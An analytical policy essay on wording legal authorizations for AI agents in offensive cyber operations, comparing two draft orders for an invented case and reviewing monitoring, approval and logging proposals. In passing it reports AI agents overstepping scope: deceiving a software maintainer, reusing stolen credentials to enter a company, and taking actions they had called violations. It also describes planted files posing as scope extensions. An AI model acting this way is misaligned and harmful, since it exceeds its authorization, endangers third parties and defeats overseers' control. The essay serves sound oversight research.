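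How useful a limit on effects is depends on its wording. An order to "stay below the level of an attack" would require the agent to judge where that level lies, which is legally unsettled. The Lieber Institute's *CyCon Comes of (AI) Age* reports that this dispute came up several times at a 2026 conference on cyber conflict. An order such as "Do not delete, encrypt or restart anything" is much easier to check, though it doesn't cover harm from permitted commands. It would also stay useful longer than a list of approved tools because, as participants in an earlier Lieber Institute workshop noted, AI-enabled tools may rewrite their own code during an operation.

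Implied powers are the least suitable limit for an AI agent because they usually depend on necessity, and what seems necessary depends on how hard the agent has looked for alternatives. An agent that stops searching after finding one route to the target can honestly call that route necessary, but it could not if it had kept searching and found two more. A clause granting implied powers therefore gives a less thorough agent more freedom, unless the clause also requires a search for less intrusive routes.

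A duty to stop works only if the agent notices that it applies. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) requires an agent that imitates state hackers in authorized exercises to pause whenever scope or legality is ambiguous. It also advises the agent to set up fallback access before any risky step. These instructions are compatible on a practice network, but in a real operation the agent might take over another stranger's router as a fallback, treating this as a precaution and not noticing that it should pause first.

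### Two draft orders for the invented example

State A wants to disable the hostile service's command server in country C for 72 hours. Its lawyers have settled what it may do in countries B and C, and its officials could write either of the following orders.

**Draft 1: a closed list**

> 1. The agent may enter the household router at address R, the hosting company's administration console at address K and the command server at address S. It may enter no other system.
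> 2. It may use the router only to relay its own commands. On the console, it may use only the control that suspends the server at S.
> 3. It may keep the server at S offline for up to 72 hours and must then restore it. It may not delete or change data there.
> 4. If it cannot proceed within these terms, it must stop and report.

**Draft 2: an objective with limits**

> 1. The agent is to keep the hostile service's command server offline for 72 hours.
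> 2. It may enter any system reasonably necessary for that purpose.
> 3. It may not cause injury, lasting damage, or more than minor disruption to anyone except the hostile service.
> 4. It may not enter health care, power or transport systems.
> 5. If it is likely to exceed a limit, it must stop and report.

Draft 2 takes its barred sectors from *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (2026), which suggests four areas as too sensitive for AI-assisted hacking, even in security tests. State A has to leave the fourth, government, off its list because its target belongs to a government.

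Now suppose the agent meets three surprises.

| Surprise | Draft 1: closed list | Draft 2: objective with limits |
|---|---|---|
| The console also controls the clinic's server | Forbids too much, and may permit too much | No clear answer |
| A found password opens an unrelated company | Forbids it clearly | Probably permits too much |
| The command server moves to a new machine | Forbids too much, and permits action against the wrong machine | Permits it, but with no answer on how sure the agent must be |

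Under Draft 1, the agent may not touch the clinic's server, which is what State A wants. But the agent may use only one control on the console, so it also may not open the customer list or check what the two servers share, even where that check would protect the clinic. If both servers depend on the same storage, and suspending one cuts off the other, the agent could obey every line of the order and still take the clinic offline.

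Draft 2 lets the agent look, but the agent must then decide whether a hosting company's console counts as a health care system because one of the company's customers is a clinic. If it does, the agent must leave, and the operation probably fails. Otherwise, the agent may stay at a control panel that can shut down the clinic's systems, guided only by the phrase "minor disruption".

The agent finds a password in the hosting company's files. The password opens the network of an accounting firm that has no link to the hostile service, and that network offers another route to the command server. Draft 1 rules out taking this route, or even trying the password to find out whose network it opens. If the console route then fails, State A loses the operation, but its officials can still be asked about the firm before anyone has broken into it.

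Under Draft 2, the agent could argue that using the firm's network is reasonably necessary once the console route has failed. Passing through quietly wouldn't injure anyone or disrupt anything, and accounting is not a barred sector. The draft doesn't protect the firm's privacy or mention the country where the firm's computers are. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took a similar step when it used credentials from an infected machine to enter a security company. If the console still works and the password would only save time, it is unclear whether using the password counts as "reasonably necessary".

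The hostile service moves to a newly rented machine, and the hosting company assigns its old address, S, to a florist. Draft 1 forbids the agent to follow the service but still permits it to suspend the florist's server for three days. An entry that identified the target by the customer's account number would exclude the florist. It would still cover the service if it moved to another machine at the same hosting company, but not if it moved to a different company.

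Draft 2 lets the agent follow the target anywhere, but it sets no standard of proof, so the agent might act on a similar file name or a single connection from a known address. The new machine could be a decoy. It could also be in a country that nobody in State A's government has considered, and the draft would still allow the agent to go there.

State A could fix much of this by combining the drafts. The order could keep Draft 1's closed list of effects, let the agent read any data on a listed system that shows who else depends on that system, and require fresh evidence that the hostile service is using a server before the agent suspends it. For new systems, the order could borrow the Dutch idea of a recorded connection to an approved system. A person would have to decide about any system that belongs to someone the order doesn't mention, which would take time.

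### The cost of asking

Suppose the agent finds 12 new systems and an official needs 20 minutes to approve each. If it finds them one at a time and must wait for each approval, the delay totals four hours. If it finds all 12 together and three officials share them, the delay falls to 80 minutes. Twenty minutes is an optimistic assumption. Canada's foreign ministry has five business days to assess the foreign policy risk of an operation, and at that pace 12 successive assessments would take 12 weeks.

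The same four hours add proportionally far more to an agent's work than to a human team's. A team that needs 16 hours would finish in 20, a quarter longer, while an agent that needs ten minutes would finish in 250, which is 25 times as long. This probably explains much of the impatience with approvals for agents. But an operation's value usually depends on when its effect happens. If a server will still be there tomorrow, a four-hour delay doesn't make it harder to disable, even if the agent could have reached it sooner.

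An automatic scope check could reduce the number of questions. If it cleared nine of the 12 systems and sent three to an official, the wait would be one hour, but no person would review the nine. If the check had a 2% chance of wrongly clearing each one, and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one wrong entry would be 1 − 0.98⁹, or about 17%.

Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues at the US Army's cyber institute at West Point write in *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* (2026) that the military loses the benefit of autonomy if people verify every action, but errors build up unnoticed if they verify too rarely. They consider how often people should verify an open problem, and suggest as one mechanism that agents flag decisions in which they have low confidence.

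That would help when an agent is unsure, but several of the agents that broke into real companies in 2026 were wrong without having much doubt. A better trigger would be the type of step the agent is about to take, such as entering a system with a new owner, crossing into a new country or causing a new type of effect. Software can't always detect these changes, but the trigger wouldn't depend on the agent's confidence in its own judgment.

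Asking also risks detection or lost access. An agent in an air-gapped network can't ask at all, so its order has to specify what to do without an answer.

### When delay defeats the purpose

*The End of the Gray Zone?* (Bahrami, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compares how closely past operations depended on timing. Glowing Symphony was only loosely tied to the daily fighting and had as much latitude in timing as espionage. Stuxnet did not have to destroy particular centrifuges on a particular day. The intruders who stole personnel files from the US Office of Personnel Management, in a theft that came to light in 2015, needed to succeed only once. A four-hour delay would hardly have mattered in any of these operations. In the US operation in Venezuela, by contrast, Caracas lost power briefly as American forces came in, and a blackout four hours later would have been useless to them.

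Even the Venezuelan case is a weaker argument for unsupervised agents than it seems. The final command had to arrive on time, but whoever prepared such a blackout would normally have gained access beforehand. Officials could have approved new systems on the path during that preparation and left only the timing to be decided that night. Much the same is true of any operation with a planned date, if the access lasts.

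Bahrami and colleagues also cite the political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer's argument that increasing the speed, intensity or control of a cyber operation tends to reduce the other two. They think AI can loosen this constraint because it comes from the limits of human operators. That is plausible for finding weaknesses and writing code, but less so for approval, which takes time because officials need to understand what they are permitting, and a faster agent gives them more to understand.

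Delay does the most damage when an attack is already in progress. Balsillie Papers' *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* calls it a "governance latency gap" when safety requires action faster than people can judge or authorize it. The paper proposes moving accountability from the moment of decision to the system's design and the constraints set in advance.

This argument is strongest for defenders' own networks. Roberto Baldoni, the first head of Italy's National Cybersecurity Agency, makes this distinction in a commentary for CEPA, a Washington research institute. He would let companies take narrow, reversible measures on systems they control, such as revoking access or isolating a machine, without waiting for specific approval. Entering the infrastructure of an adversary or a third country would still require government authorization. The harder case is when the quickest way to stop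 an attack is to disable the foreign server behind it. A state could approve a short list of reversible effects in advance for this, much as PPD-20 allowed an agency head to act in an emergency, but with the agent's permitted steps written out.

### Whether the existing rules are enough

One argument for keeping the existing rules is that human operators improvise too. The Glowing Symphony team had no rule about guessing the answer to a security question. Canadian ministers authorize whole classes of activity, and PPD-20 never defined "essential and inherent". States have run operations under such texts for years. On this argument, an AI agent's order doesn't need to cover every surprise, because no human operator's order ever has.

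Defenders of the existing rules can add that the law already holds a state responsible for what its agent does. Dotterrer and colleagues note that agents might avoid mistakes people make under stress, and they cite research suggesting that an AI system can sometimes act in the spirit of the law of armed conflict without a human in the loop.

The main objection is that vague standards work because the people who write and apply them share much background judgment. A minister who signs an authorization for what is "reasonably necessary" doesn't have to add that operators may not blackmail a technician at the hosting company, because they would all find it outrageous. The UK's AISI relied on such shared judgment in its July test, and an agent deceived a software maintainer.

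Csernatoni and Pawlak (2026) trace the problem to training in *When AI Agents Attack*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They argue that reinforcement learning rewards an agent for completing its task and makes it indifferent to the means, so it will use any available route and disregard the spirit of its constraints. This is too strong as a claim about all agents, because training can also teach restraint, as the differences between models in AISI's tests suggest. But the argument does explain why a drafter should not count on an agent to fill in what an order leaves unwritten.

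The other objection concerns responsibility. A human operator can be punished, can refuse an order, and can testify about it afterwards. Dotterrer and colleagues observe that the people who wrote rules of engagement assumed human agency throughout, and think militaries will have to revisit those rules. Csernatoni and Pawlak accept that states stay legally responsible but expect evidence to be the difficulty, since an investigator may be unable to establish whether anyone intended a given step.

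An agent also has trouble knowing who is giving it orders. Human operators know their commander and can check an order in person. *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* concludes that agents cannot reliably verify whether an authorization is genuine. Language models receive instructions and data in a single stream of text, so a defender could plant a file on the command server that reads like an extension of the agent's scope. *ATOBench* includes a sensible instruction to treat everything from the target as evidence and never as a command, but the agent still has to follow it. State A would do better to keep the list in software outside the agent and have that software accept additions only with an official's digital signature.

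Defenders of the existing rules can fairly reply that this comparison lacks a human baseline. Researchers now publish how often AI agents leave their scope, but no government publishes how often its own hackers do, so human operators may exceed their limits more often than outsiders know. Even so, a person who exceeds the limits usually does so in one operation at a time, often with colleagues in the room. An error in a widely copied agent can recur in every operation that uses it.

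Much of the disagreement is about whether an agent applies a standard as the officials who wrote it would. A state could test this by writing a hundred surprises like the accounting firm's password, asking a group of officials what the order permits in each, and putting the agent in the same situations on a practice network. If the agent's actions matched the officials' answers about as often as the officials agreed with one another, the existing wording would be good enough for that agent and that type of operation. The test would have to score the agent's actions, because models have sometimes described an action as a violation and then taken it.

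### Proposals for authorizing agents

Csernatoni and Pawlak want governments to first make a political choice about which functions to delegate to agents, then derive the technical rules from it. For high-risk deployments, they call for political approval and a documented risk assessment, rather than leaving these decisions to operational discretion or vendors' promises. They propose red lines against autonomous operations targeting civilian critical infrastructure, hospitals, and nuclear command and control.

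Their other main demand is for control while an agent is running, with clear limits on what it may do, logs of its actions, reports of failures, and a way to suspend an agent whose behavior changes. They doubt that certification before use is enough, because an agent that passes today may act differently next month in another environment. They address their recommendations to the European Union and mostly have in mind organizations that run agents inside their own networks. The EU's AI Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military or national security purposes, so member states would have to adopt such rules for their armed forces separately.

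The proposal for political approval has support in the United States. Just Security's article on autonomous agents recommends executive-level authorization with a documented risk assessment for high-risk offensive operations, on the model of covert action. The article argues that cyber operations between rival states have rarely escalated partly because people could pause, redirect or abort them. High-level approval would make a political leader answer for the decision to use an agent, but aborting the operation would still depend on someone being able to reach the agent.

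Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* applies similar ideas to the August 2026 program for private companies, which does not exclude AI agents. It proposes eight safeguards:

- tests on realistic practice networks before use
- certification by senior officials and political leaders, with notice to Congress even if they refuse
- monitoring in real time
- built-in means to constrain an agent or shut it down
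- detailed logs that nobody can alter
- a narrower set of targets, where the benefit clearly outweighs the risk
- heavier penalties for companies that are negligent or break their contracts
- stricter reporting when an operation exceeds its limits.

Some of these safeguards would work better together than others. Tamper-proof logs would make up for an agent's unreliable account of its own actions. Heavier penalties, however, would give companies more reason not to make the reports that the last safeguard requires. The narrower target set would keep agents away from the most dangerous adversaries but would do little to protect third parties whose systems lie on the agent's path, since even a minor gang may rent space on a machine that a clinic also uses.

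In the invented example, political approval would help most with decisions that State A can make before launch, such as whether to operate in country C and whether to use an agent. Real-time monitoring could show an official that the agent had opened the clinic's page on the console. The order would still need a clause about strangers' systems to cover the accounting firm's password, because a monitor can block the agent from using the password only if the order forbids it.
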